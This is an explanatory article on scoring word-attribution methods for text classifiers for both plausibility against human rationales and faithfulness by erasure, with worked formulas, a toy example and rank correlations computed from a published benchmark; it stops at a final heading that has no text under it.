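# Plausibility and faithfulness scores of the same attribution methods: how far they agree

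## The two tests of a word-highlighting explanation

An attribution method scores each word of an input by its importance to one prediction of a machine-learning model. The scores are usually shown as a heat-map, which is the text with the high-scoring words shaded. Engineers use heat-maps to debug text classifiers, and a product can show one to its users as the reason for a decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) mentions dozens of methods proposed over the last decade, which often rank the features of the same input differently. Anyone using these methods therefore needs a way to tell a good heat-map from a bad one.

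*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) uses the example of a film review that calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and says the reviewer is "not going to waste any more words on it". Suppose a sentiment classifier labels the review negative, and an attribution method gives its highest scores to "extraordinarily" and "horrendous". We can ask whether a person would pick these words to justify the label, and whether the classifier used them. Anyone who reads English can answer the first question by marking up the review, but the second requires examining the model. If the classifier had learned from its training data that reviews containing "waste" are negative, and gave the other words almost no weight, the heat-map would highlight words that a person would choose but that the classifier barely used.

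### Where the scores come from

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output, usually a probability, for the class in question, and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the words of the input. A neural network receives each word as an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the word.

Gradient methods compute word scores from the network's derivatives. The simplest, saliency, takes the gradient of the output with respect to each word's embedding, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which measures how steeply the output would change if the embedding shifted slightly. This gradient is a vector, so the user has to reduce it to one number per word. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the two most common ways, averaging the vector's entries and taking its length (the L2 norm). The average keeps a sign but lets positive and negative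 entries cancel, while the length has no sign and so cannot separate words that push towards the label from words that push against it. Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the embedding, $x_i \times \partial f/\partial x_i$, by analogy with a linear model, where each feature adds exactly its coefficient times its value to the output.

Both break down where the output is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of any signal, to the real input:

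$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole rise. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding as the baseline and find that 20 to 300 gradient steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%.

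Perturbation methods use only the model's output on altered inputs, not its internals. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a neutral stand-in and scores the word by how much the output falls, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$. This undercounts redundant words. If either of two synonyms is enough for the prediction, each scores zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, would give each synonym half the credit. A word's Shapley value is the average change in output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one by one to an empty input. Since $n$ words have $n!$ orders, Shapley value sampling uses a fixed number of random ones. LIME generates many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a linear model to the results, whose coefficients are the scores. Atanasova and colleagues classify LIME as a "simplification" method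 because the fitted model stands in for the real one, but it also perturbs the input.

Many networks already compute attention weights when they make a prediction. An attention layer summarises the input as a weighted average of its word representations, and the weights are positive and add up to one, so they look like importance scores. Raw attention uses them directly. But by the time a representation reaches the attention layer, it has usually absorbed information from the surrounding words, so a large weight on the fifth position need not mean that the fifth word mattered. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) attribute the difficulty of interpreting the weights to this mixing. Attention rollout tries to undo the mixing in transformers, which stack many attention layers. It averages each layer's matrix of weights $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, to allow for the connections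 that carry a representation past the layer unchanged, and multiplies the results from the first layer to the last: $\tilde A_L \cdots \tilde A_1$, with $\tilde A = (A + I)/2$.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the words. In the basic rule each unit $j$ receives a share in proportion to what it fed into the units $k$ above it:

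$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}} R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the unit's activation, $w_{jk}$ the weight of the connection, and $R$ the relevance. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the network's constant terms absorb. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the scores depend on how the network is built. They construct two networks that give the same output for every input but get different scores from layer-wise relevance propagation.

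Even methods without this defect can disagree on very small examples. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller of the two along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that every method of this kind rests on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, path or way of altering the input. A heat-map therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the method that produced it.

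### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. To show the harm in confusing them, the paper describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge acts on a reason the model did not use.

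So nobody can measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. Anyone who could judge faithfulness by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out testing faithfulness against correct labels, since the explanation of a wrong prediction has to be faithful too. They do not accept better decisions by users as proof either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn which predictions to trust and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words and punctuation had nothing to do with how the model made its predictions.

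The other test checks the heat-map against the model itself. Erasure tests whether the highlighted words matter more to the prediction than the others by deleting or masking words and measuring the change in the output. DeYoung and colleagues use two erasure scores. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted label's probability falls when the top-scored words are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words are kept.

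A faithfulness score of this sort is only evidence of faithfulness, and it can mislead. Erasure assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. Text with words removed may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated this effect from a fault in the model or the attribution method, so they relied on axioms instead. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes two sentences that differ only in their last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other, both of which the model labels correctly. Deleting that word leaves the same text in both cases, so the model must give both the same label. The label of one sentence therefore doesn't change, and the test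 fails an explanation that correctly highlighted the last word.

The plausibility score is also a proxy. It measures how closely a heat-map matches the words people marked beforehand, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility by whether the heat-map convinces the reader. Readers may well be convinced by words they would not have marked.

### Human rationales

A human rationale is the set of words that annotators marked as the evidence for a label. Two collections of rationales recur in work on attribution methods, and they were gathered in quite different ways.

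The first, e-SNLI, concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. These labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to explain the labels of some 570,000 sentence pairs. The workers saw each pair with its label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote a one-sentence explanation that reused at least half of those words. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", which are labelled a contradiction, the highlighted words are "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". Workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment and at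 least one in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation or test pair has three.

The movie reviews are older and longer. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, started from 2,000 reviews, half of them positive, and one of the three annotated 1,800 of them. The guidelines told annotators to highlight words that would tell someone to see the film or not to see it, but not to go out of their way to mark everything. Annotators could also skim plot summaries. The highlighted evidence is therefore sound but incomplete. When DeYoung and colleagues later paid two people to mark every piece of support in each of 200 reviews, the marked share of the text was 19.1% in the validation portion, against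 9.35% in the original training reviews. A heat-map that highlights an insult the original annotators left unmarked counts as a miss under the older rationales but a hit under the newer ones.

The share of words marked also matters because it determines how well a random highlight would do. Published figures for e-SNLI differ. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) gives 18% of words, a large part of them verbs, nouns and adjectives, while DeYoung and colleagues, who count premise and hypothesis as separate texts, give 27.3% for the training data.

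People agree fairly well, though not completely, about which words to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority and found a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.74 on e-SNLI and 0.71 on the movie reviews. Annotators disagree mostly about how much to mark. In a smaller trial by Zaidan and colleagues, the annotator who marked the least chose about 5 passages per review, and the one who marked the most chose about 11. About 91% of the first annotator's passages overlapped with someone else's, but only 40% of the second's overlapped with the first's.

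Neutral pairs in e-SNLI have a worse problem because their label depends on what the premise leaves out, which nobody can highlight. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise researchers to avoid human rationales that do not by themselves indicate the label.

### Why the scores might agree, and why they need not

There is a reasonable argument that plausibility and faithfulness scores should agree. If the marked words are the evidence for the label, an accurate model must use them, and a faithful explanation of that model will highlight them. Zaidan and colleagues based a training method on a version of this idea, that a correct model should be less sure a review is positive once someone has masked the words that support the label. Their data give the idea some support, since a classifier trained on reviews with the rationales cut out did significantly worse on whole reviews than one trained on the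 full text.

The weak step is "cannot be accurate without using them". In the same experiments the unmarked text also helped the classifier to learn, so it too carried information about the label. On the inference task, Camburu and colleagues cite a model that receives only the hypothesis and still gets 67% of labels right, where guessing among the three would get about a third. Certain words appear more often under certain labels, which makes them a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label but that people would not accept as evidence. A faithful heat-map of that model could not shade any word of the premise, so on every contradiction it would miss at least one word that the annotators had to mark. Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients on a model that sorts questions by expected answer type and found that the name "charles" was a trigger for "yes/no". No annotator would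 mark that name, but a developer would want to know that the model uses it.

A model can also be right for a good reason that the annotator didn't mark. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a text in which "great" appears twice and the annotator highlights one occurrence, while the model may legitimately use the other. When the model is wrong, the mismatch is more fundamental, because the annotator's rationale supports the correct label and the explanation is for the label the model predicted.

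Plausibility depends on the heat-map and the annotators, while faithfulness depends on the heat-map and the model, so an attribution method can do well on one and fail the other. For example, a routine that shaded every adjective in every review would probably agree with the annotators better than chance, even though it would not use a model.

Two patterns count as a dissociation between the scores. In the first, method A beats method B on plausibility but loses to it on faithfulness, for the same model and data. A developer who chose the more plausible method would then get the less faithful one. In the second, a method does well on one score but no better on the other than the random baseline, which is the score of a random ordering of the words. A single method is enough to show this second pattern. Either pattern can occur without the other. Methods can rank differently on the two scores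 while all of them beat the random baseline, and a plausible method that only matches the baseline on faithfulness can still rank first on both scores if the other methods do worse.

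## How to score the same explanations on both tests

To find out whether a group of attribution methods shows either pattern, an evaluator has to score the same heat-maps on both tests. The procedure has seven steps, most of which involve a choice that changes the scores, sometimes by more than switching methods would.

Many later studies take their scoring rules from ERASER, a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. It converts seven existing English datasets into one format, with a text, a label and a human rationale for every example. The texts range from e-SNLI's sentence pairs, which average 16 words, to reports of clinical trials, which average more than 4,700. In most of the datasets the annotators marked whole sentences, so a method that highlights three important words in a marked sentence misses most of what the annotator marked. The annotators marked phrases in the movie reviews and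 single words in e-SNLI. DeYoung and colleagues do not single out any metric as the right one, and they released the test data publicly partly because they did not consider the choice of metrics settled.

In an invented example, a classifier gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the review "Wonderful acting in this Spielberg film". People marked "wonderful" and "acting" as the evidence. Method A ranks "wonderful" first and "acting" second. Method B ranks "Spielberg" first, then "wonderful", then "acting".

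### Fix the model, the examples and the label

Both tests should use the same trained model and the same examples. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, scored eight methods on both tests, but they measured plausibility on e-SNLI with BERT and faithfulness on a different inference dataset with two multilingual transformers. If a method does well on one of their tests and badly on the other, the difference may be due to the change of model and data.

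The examples also need human rationales, which some datasets have only for certain labels. In HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts, annotators marked words only in the posts they considered hateful or offensive. An evaluator can measure faithfulness by erasure on the other posts but cannot compute a plausibility score for them, so a fair comparison leaves them out.

A method gives separate attribution scores for each label, so the evaluator has to decide which label to explain. ERASER's erasure scores use the predicted label, but Atanasova and colleagues measure plausibility using attributions for the gold label, the one the dataset counts as correct. When the model is wrong, these labels differ, so an evaluator who followed both conventions would score two different heat-maps, and the plausibility score would be for an explanation of an answer the model didn't give.

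Explaining the predicted label in both tests removes that problem, but when the prediction is wrong, the human rationale still supports the other label. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026), which trains a small network to predict human rationales from attention weights, evaluates only the examples that the classifier got right. That is reasonable for the plausibility score, but it leaves out the mistakes, which a developer would most like to understand. An evaluator can recover some of the lost information by computing the erasure scores twice, once on the correct predictions and once on all predictions.

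Zaman and Belinkov also tried explaining the model's loss on the gold label, which is the error that training tries to reduce, instead of the score of the top prediction. For occlusion, this lowered the plausibility score from 0.547 to 0.476 but improved both erasure scores, with comprehensiveness rising from 0.290 to 0.308 and sufficiency falling from 0.289 to 0.266. The scores for Shapley value sampling moved in the same directions, so changing the explained output made both methods look less plausible and more faithful. The checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose for attribution studies begins with the model and the exact output being explained, whether that is a probability, a loss or the raw class score before conversion to a probability.

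### Compute the attributions

For gradient methods, the most important choice at this step is whether to reduce each word's vector to its average or its length. When Zaman and Belinkov switched from the average to the length with Input×Gradient, plausibility rose from 0.395 to 0.651, while comprehensiveness rose only from 0.295 to 0.315. Atanasova and colleagues found that gradient methods with averaging agreed with annotators about as poorly as explanations of untrained models, or worse. They suspect that averaging hundreds of values smooths out the differences between words. A study that reports "Input×Gradient" without naming the reduction therefore omits the more important part of the method.

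It also helps to check that the methods being compared really are different. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes only non-negative gradients back through ReLU units. In Zaman and Belinkov's tables, its length-based version has the same scores as length-based saliency on every test, to the last printed digit. This is probably because their models use a smoother function instead of ReLU, so guided backpropagation has nothing to change. Counting both methods as evidence for gradients would count one result twice.

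### Turn subword scores into word scores

Transformers split rare words into pieces, so the attribution method scores pieces, while annotators mark whole words. One solution is to add the pieces' scores, average them or take the largest. In the invented example, suppose the model splits "Spielberg" into two pieces with scores of 0.3 and 0.2 and keeps "wonderful" whole with a score of 0.4. Adding gives "Spielberg" 0.5 and ranks it first. Averaging gives it 0.25 and taking the largest gives it 0.3, so "wonderful" ranks first in both cases.

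Adding the scores of a word's pieces suits Integrated Gradients and Shapley values because their scores sum to the change in the model's output, so a word's total is its share of that change. Adding is less suitable for vector lengths, whose total has no such meaning. Lengths are also never negative, so a word can score higher just because it is split into more pieces.

Perturbation methods can avoid merging by removing whole words. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports that, for spoken input, perturbing whole words gives much more reliable word scores than merging scores from finer slices of the recording. Text is a different medium, but whole words can be removed there too.

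The other solution keeps the attribution scores as they are and converts the human rationale. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a software library for scoring explanations, treats every piece of a marked word as marked, and Mihaila does the same. A marked word split into three pieces then counts three times in the agreement scores, and a cut-off may keep only some of a word's pieces. Sarpong and Commey warn against comparing attributions over words with attributions over pieces unless the study states how it grouped the pieces.

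### Choose how many words to keep

Some of the formulas need a definite set of highlighted words, usually the $k$ words with the highest scores. DeYoung and colleagues set $k$ for each dataset to the average length of its human rationales. In the data that Atanasova and colleagues use, that would be about 5 of 27 words for e-SNLI and about 56 of 835 for the movie reviews.

Using a single $k$ for a whole dataset limits the score on any example where people marked more or fewer than $k$ words. If an example has $h$ marked words, the highest token F1 (defined below) that any method can reach is $2\min(k,h)/(k+h)$. With $k=5$ and two marked words, a perfect ranking gets 0.57. Setting $k=h$ for each example removes the limit and makes precision equal to recall, but it gives the method information that isn't available for a new text.

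The value of $k$ also affects how similar the methods look. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) points out that a low $k$ can exclude important words, while a high one includes unimportant words and artificially raises the agreement between methods. It uses a "dynamic" $k$, which keeps a word only if its score is higher than those of both neighbours and above the average for the text, so the number of words kept varies by text and method. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that these counts came out near the average number of words people had marked, which makes the rule useful for data without human rationales. However, the rule drops a high-scoring word next to a higher-scoring one, so in "wonderful acting" it could keep only one of the two words that the annotators marked.

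In the invented example people marked two words, so $k=2$. Method A keeps "wonderful" and "acting", and method B keeps "Spielberg" and "wonderful".

### Score agreement with the human rationale

Let $r$ be the set of words the method keeps and $H$ the human rationale. Token F1 combines precision, the share of the kept words that people marked, with recall, the share of the marked words that the method kept:

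$$\text{precision}=\frac{|r\cap H|}{|r|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|r\cap H|}{|H|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Method A keeps exactly the marked words, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1.0. Method B keeps two words, and only one of them is among the two marked words, so all three scores are 0.5.

Overlap F1 works on unbroken runs of words, or spans. The overlap of two spans $a$ and $b$ is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that either covers:

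$$\mathrm{IOU}(a,b)=\frac{|a\cap b|}{|a\cup b|}$$

In ERASER a kept span matches a human span if their overlap is more than 0.5. Because the threshold is above one half, a span can match at most one span on the other side. With $M$ matches, $m$ kept spans and $n$ human spans, precision is $M/m$, recall is $M/n$, and

$$F_1^{\text{overlap}}=\frac{2M}{m+n}$$

Method A's span "wonderful acting" matches the human span exactly, so it scores 1.0. Method B keeps two separate one-word spans. "Wonderful" covers one of the two words in the human span, an overlap of 0.5, but a match requires more than 0.5, so B scores 0. Attanasio and colleagues skip the matching and report the average overlap of the two word sets, which gives B one shared word out of three, or 0.33. The overlap rule heavily penalizes scattered highlights, so it suits data in which people marked phrases but puts methods that pick out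 single words at a disadvantage.

Both measures depend on $k$, but average precision uses the whole ranking. It goes down the list from the highest score and adds up the precision at each point, weighted by the increase in recall there:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_{t}(\text{recall}_t-\text{recall}_{t-1})\,\text{precision}_t$$

Only the positions of the marked words contribute to average precision (AP), since recall doesn't rise anywhere else. Method A ranks these words first and second, so precision is 1 at both positions and AP is 1.0. Method B ranks them second and third, where precision is 1/2 and 2/3, so AP is (0.50 + 0.67)/2 = 0.58. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over all examples. ERASER reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is also computed by going down the ranking one word at a time. Neither measure requires choosing $k$, and either would be the best choice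 for a study that reports only one plausibility score for attribution methods.

### Score erasure

Let $f(x)$ now be the probability of the predicted label for the full text, $f(x\setminus r)$ its probability once the kept words are gone, and $f(r)$ its probability when only they remain. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)$$

The full review gets a probability of 0.90 for "positive", and both scores are drops from that figure. Without method A's words, the review reads "in this Spielberg film" and gets 0.80. With only A's words, it gets 0.65. A therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.25. Without method B's words, "acting in this film" gets 0.45, and "Wonderful Spielberg" alone gets 0.88, so B has a comprehensiveness of 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.02. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so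 B does better on both. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model gave its prediction a higher probability after the method's chosen words were removed.

The flip rate counts changes of label instead of changes in probability. With $\hat y(\cdot)$ for the model's predicted label and $N$ examples, it is

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i\setminus r_i)\neq \hat y(x_i)\big]$$

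where the bracket counts 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. If the invented classifier has only two labels, removing B's words flips the prediction, because 0.45 is below one half, and removing A's does not. The flip rate is easy to explain to a non-specialist, but it is coarse. A fall from 0.90 to 0.55 counts for nothing, and a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts in full, so on a very confident model most methods may get rates near zero.

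All three depend on $k$, and removing 56 words from a review is not comparable with removing 5 from a sentence pair. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat the erasure at several cut-offs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and average the results. They call this the area over the perturbation curve. If $r_b$ is the set of words up to cut-off $b$ and $B$ the set of cut-offs, the averaged comprehensiveness is

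$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{b=0}^{|B|}\big[f(x)-f(x\setminus r_b)\big]$$

and the averaged sufficiency replaces $f(x\setminus r_b)$ with $f(r_b)$.

Scores from different programs may not be comparable, because programs can differ in two details of the average. Read literally, the formula includes a cut-off of zero, where comprehensiveness is always zero, so a program that averages only the five nonzero cut-offs will report a comprehensiveness 1.2 times as large. Rounding also matters for short texts. In a six-word review, 1%, 5% and 10% all come to less than one word. If the program rounds up, those three terms depend only on the top-ranked word, and if it rounds down, they are zero.

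Other studies use other grids. Attanasio and colleagues go from 10% to 100% in steps of ten. DeYoung and colleagues track the probability of a label, but Atanasova and colleagues track the model's performance on the task, over the same range as Attanasio and colleagues, and report the area under the resulting curve. Whether a larger or smaller area is better needs checking. The formula Atanasova and colleagues print uses the fall in performance, so a larger area would be better, but a later software package that adopts the measure treats a smaller area as better, which would be correct for a curve of performance itself.

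#### Deleting or masking

DeYoung and colleagues delete the words, and Atanasova and colleagues replace them with a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. For large language models, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) replaces the important words with "[REDACTED]".

Deleting words joins the remaining ones, sometimes into a fluent text with a different meaning. For example, "in this Spielberg film" is a natural phrase that no longer contains an opinion. A mask keeps the other words in their places and shows that something is missing, but it works only if the model treats the placeholder as a blank. Sarpong and Commey note that the curve from progressive deletion depends on the replacement value, so two studies that used different replacements have not run quite the same test. It is safest to run both versions and check whether the methods rank in the same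 order.

### Add a random baseline

These scores are hard to interpret without a random baseline on the same examples. DeYoung and colleagues compute one by assigning random scores to the words, running the whole procedure and averaging over ten runs. The random baseline's area under the precision-recall curve is 0.357 on e-SNLI but only 0.014 on the clinical trial reports, because annotators marked such a small part of those long texts. A method that scored 0.30 would be worse than chance on e-SNLI and far better than chance on the clinical trial reports.

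For average precision the expected random score has an exact formula. In a text of $n$ words, $h$ of them marked,

$$E[\mathrm{AP}]=\frac{1}{n}\left[H_n+\frac{h-1}{n-1}\,(n-H_n)\right],\qquad H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$$

The average precision expected from a random ranking of the words is close to the share of marked words in a long text, but well above it in a short one. With six words, two of them marked, it is 0.53. Method B's score of 0.58, the second highest, is barely better than that.

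Erasure scores need a random baseline just as much, and it has to be computed by running the model. When DeYoung and colleagues kept only randomly chosen words, the average sufficiency was 0.330 on the movie reviews and 0.122 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Lower sufficiency is better, so a score of 0.2 would be better than chance on the reviews but worse than chance on FEVER. *ReAGent* (2024) divides each method's score by the random score and takes the logarithm, so zero means no better than chance and a negative value means worse. This ratio is unstable when the random score is close to zero, as it is for comprehensiveness on some ERASER datasets.

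Some baselines don't rank the tokens. Mihaila's baseline, for example, marks each token independently, with a probability equal to the share of marked tokens in the training data. This works for F1, which requires only a set of words, but not for average precision or erasure at several cut-offs, which require a ranking. Every baseline should use the same merging, $k$ and replacement as the real methods.

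The table gives all the scores for the invented example. Its last column gives the score expected from picking two words at random or, for average precision, from putting all six in random order.

| Score | Method A | Method B | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Overlap F1 (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Average precision (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
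| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.10 | 0.45 | needs the model |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.02 | needs the model |
| Label flips when the top two words go | no | yes | needs the model |

Method A scores better than method B on every agreement measure but worse on every erasure measure. A reader who saw only the first three rows would choose A and would not learn that this classifier depends on the director's name. The evaluator would fill in the remaining cells by running the model on the review with each of the 15 possible pairs of words removed, and on each pair alone. If removing a random pair lowered the probability by 0.10 or more on average, A's comprehensiveness would be no better than chance, and A would show the second kind of dissociation as well as the first.

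### Software that computes both scores

Evaluators can avoid writing all this code from scratch by using ferret, a Python library that works with transformer classifiers from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. It runs saliency, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP, a family of programs that estimate Shapley values. For each method, it computes comprehensiveness, sufficiency, token F1, the average overlap described above and the area under the precision-recall curve. It also computes a third faithfulness score, the rank correlation between the attributions and the effect of leaving out each word in turn.

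ferret also discards every word with a negative score before it erases anything, on the grounds that such words count against the label. One of the demonstrations that Attanasio and colleagues give shows what this can do. The sentence is "Great movie for a great nap!", and the classifier misses the joke and gives "positive" a probability of 0.92. Integrated Gradients, in the version that multiplies by the input, gave every token a negative score, which left nothing to erase. Its comprehensiveness came out as 0.00 and its sufficiency as 1.00, which cannot be a measured fall in probability because the model had only 0.92 to lose. Yet on the leave-one-out correlation the same attributions had the best score of the six methods, 0.52. The two erasure scores here reflect a filtering rule and say little about the ranking of the words.

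*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a newer package that covers eight attribution methods and keeps ERASER's three agreement scores, including overlap F1 with matching. It differs mainly in how it erases words. Dhaini and colleagues consider removing words completely to be an inaccurate test, so they use "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that randomly blank out part of each word's representation, with the amount depending on the word's score. This avoids a hard cut-off, but the results are not comparable with those of ferret or ERASER. The package also measures how concentrated the scores are on a few words, which concerns readability and is not part of either test.

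In the demonstrations of both packages, the method that scored best on faithfulness was not the one that scored best on plausibility. On ten HateXplain posts labelled as hate speech, Attanasio and colleagues found SHAP the most faithful method and plain gradients the most plausible, with SHAP second. On the full set of movie reviews, Dhaini and colleagues found that SHAP did best on plausibility, while the most faithful method was DeepLIFT, which traces the difference between the network's activations on the real input and on a reference input. Both exercises were meant to demonstrate the software, and ten posts are far too few to rank methods. SHAP led on faithfulness in one demonstration and on plausibility in the other, but the data, the classifier and the kind of erasure all differed between them, so the results can't show which of these caused the change.

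## How to compare the two rankings, worked on a published benchmark

Scoring the same attribution methods for plausibility and faithfulness produces two rankings, and the evaluator then has to measure how similar they are. The benchmark that Atanasova and colleagues published in 2020 is useful for practice because its appendix gives both scores for nine methods on each of three models and three datasets. The models are old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the arithmetic is the same for any model.

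The strongest of the three models is BERT, a transformer pre-trained on a large body of text. The CNN (convolutional neural network) examines short windows of neighbouring words, and the LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the text word by word in order. On the movie reviews, BERT reaches a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the labels) of 0.856, the CNN 0.773 and the LSTM 0.567.

The three datasets are e-SNLI, the movie reviews, and tweets labeled positive, negative or neutral. Annotators marked about half the words in the tweets, so a random ordering of the words gets a MAP of 0.573 on them, compared with 0.297 on e-SNLI and 0.079 on the long reviews.

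Atanasova and colleagues compare nine methods: Shapley value sampling, LIME, occlusion, and two versions each of saliency, Input×Gradient and guided backpropagation. One version averages the vector for a word, and the other takes its L2 norm. For plausibility, they report MAP. For faithfulness, they report the area under the curve of the model's F1 as more of the top-scored words are masked, on a scale from 0 to 100. If a method has found the words that matter, F1 drops early and the area is small, so lower is better. Every figure is an average over five copies of the model trained from different random starting points.

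### Spearman's coefficient by hand

MAP and the erasure area are on different scales, and nothing suggests that a given gain in one should match a fixed gain in the other. Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, written ρ, avoids the problem by using only the order of the scores. The evaluator ranks the $n$ methods on each test, takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each method, and computes

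$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if both tests put the methods in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows the calculation for BERT on the movie reviews. Rank 1 is the best score in each column, which is the highest MAP in one and the lowest erasure area in the other.

| Method | MAP | Rank | Erasure area | Rank | $d^2$ |
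|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient (L2) | 0.193 | 1 | 50.22 | 4 | 9 |
| Guided backpropagation (L2) | 0.189 | 2 | 49.47 | 3 | 1 |
| Saliency (L2) | 0.188 | 3 | 49.05 | 1 | 4 |
| Saliency (mean) | 0.187 | 4 | 49.32 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.168 | 5 | 65.84 | 7 | 4 |
| LIME | 0.127 | 6 | 59.04 | 5 | 1 |
| Input×Gradient (mean) | 0.118 | 7 | 64.47 | 6 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation (mean) | 0.109 | 8 | 67.68 | 8 | 0 |
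| Occlusion | 0.091 | 9 | 69.00 | 9 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 24, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 24)/(9 × 80) = 0.80. An evaluator who gave the raw columns to a statistics program would get −0.80, because a good method has a high MAP but a low area. Ranking the methods from best to worst in both columns before computing ρ avoids this.

The short formula is exact only when no two methods have the same score. Tied methods each get the average of the places they occupy, and ρ is then the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. For the CNN on e-SNLI, three methods tie at a MAP of 0.600, so each gets rank 2. The short formula gives 0.62, but the correct figure is 0.61. The ties come from rounding to three decimals, so the unrounded scores might give a slightly different coefficient.

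Atanasova and colleagues do not report these coefficients, but their published scores are enough to compute all nine:

| Model | e-SNLI | Movie reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| CNN | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| LSTM | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

All nine correlations are positive and eight are above 0.6. On this evidence, a method at the top of the plausibility ranking is usually near the top of the faithfulness ranking too.

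The CNN on the movie reviews is the exception. Seven of its nine methods have a MAP between 0.113 and 0.125, with standard deviations of up to 0.005 across the five copies of the model, so their order on plausibility is close to arbitrary. Their erasure areas differ much more. LIME has the highest MAP, 0.125, compared with 0.115 for L2 saliency, but its erasure area is 59.09, ten points worse than L2 saliency's 49.04.

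### A high correlation without a faithful method

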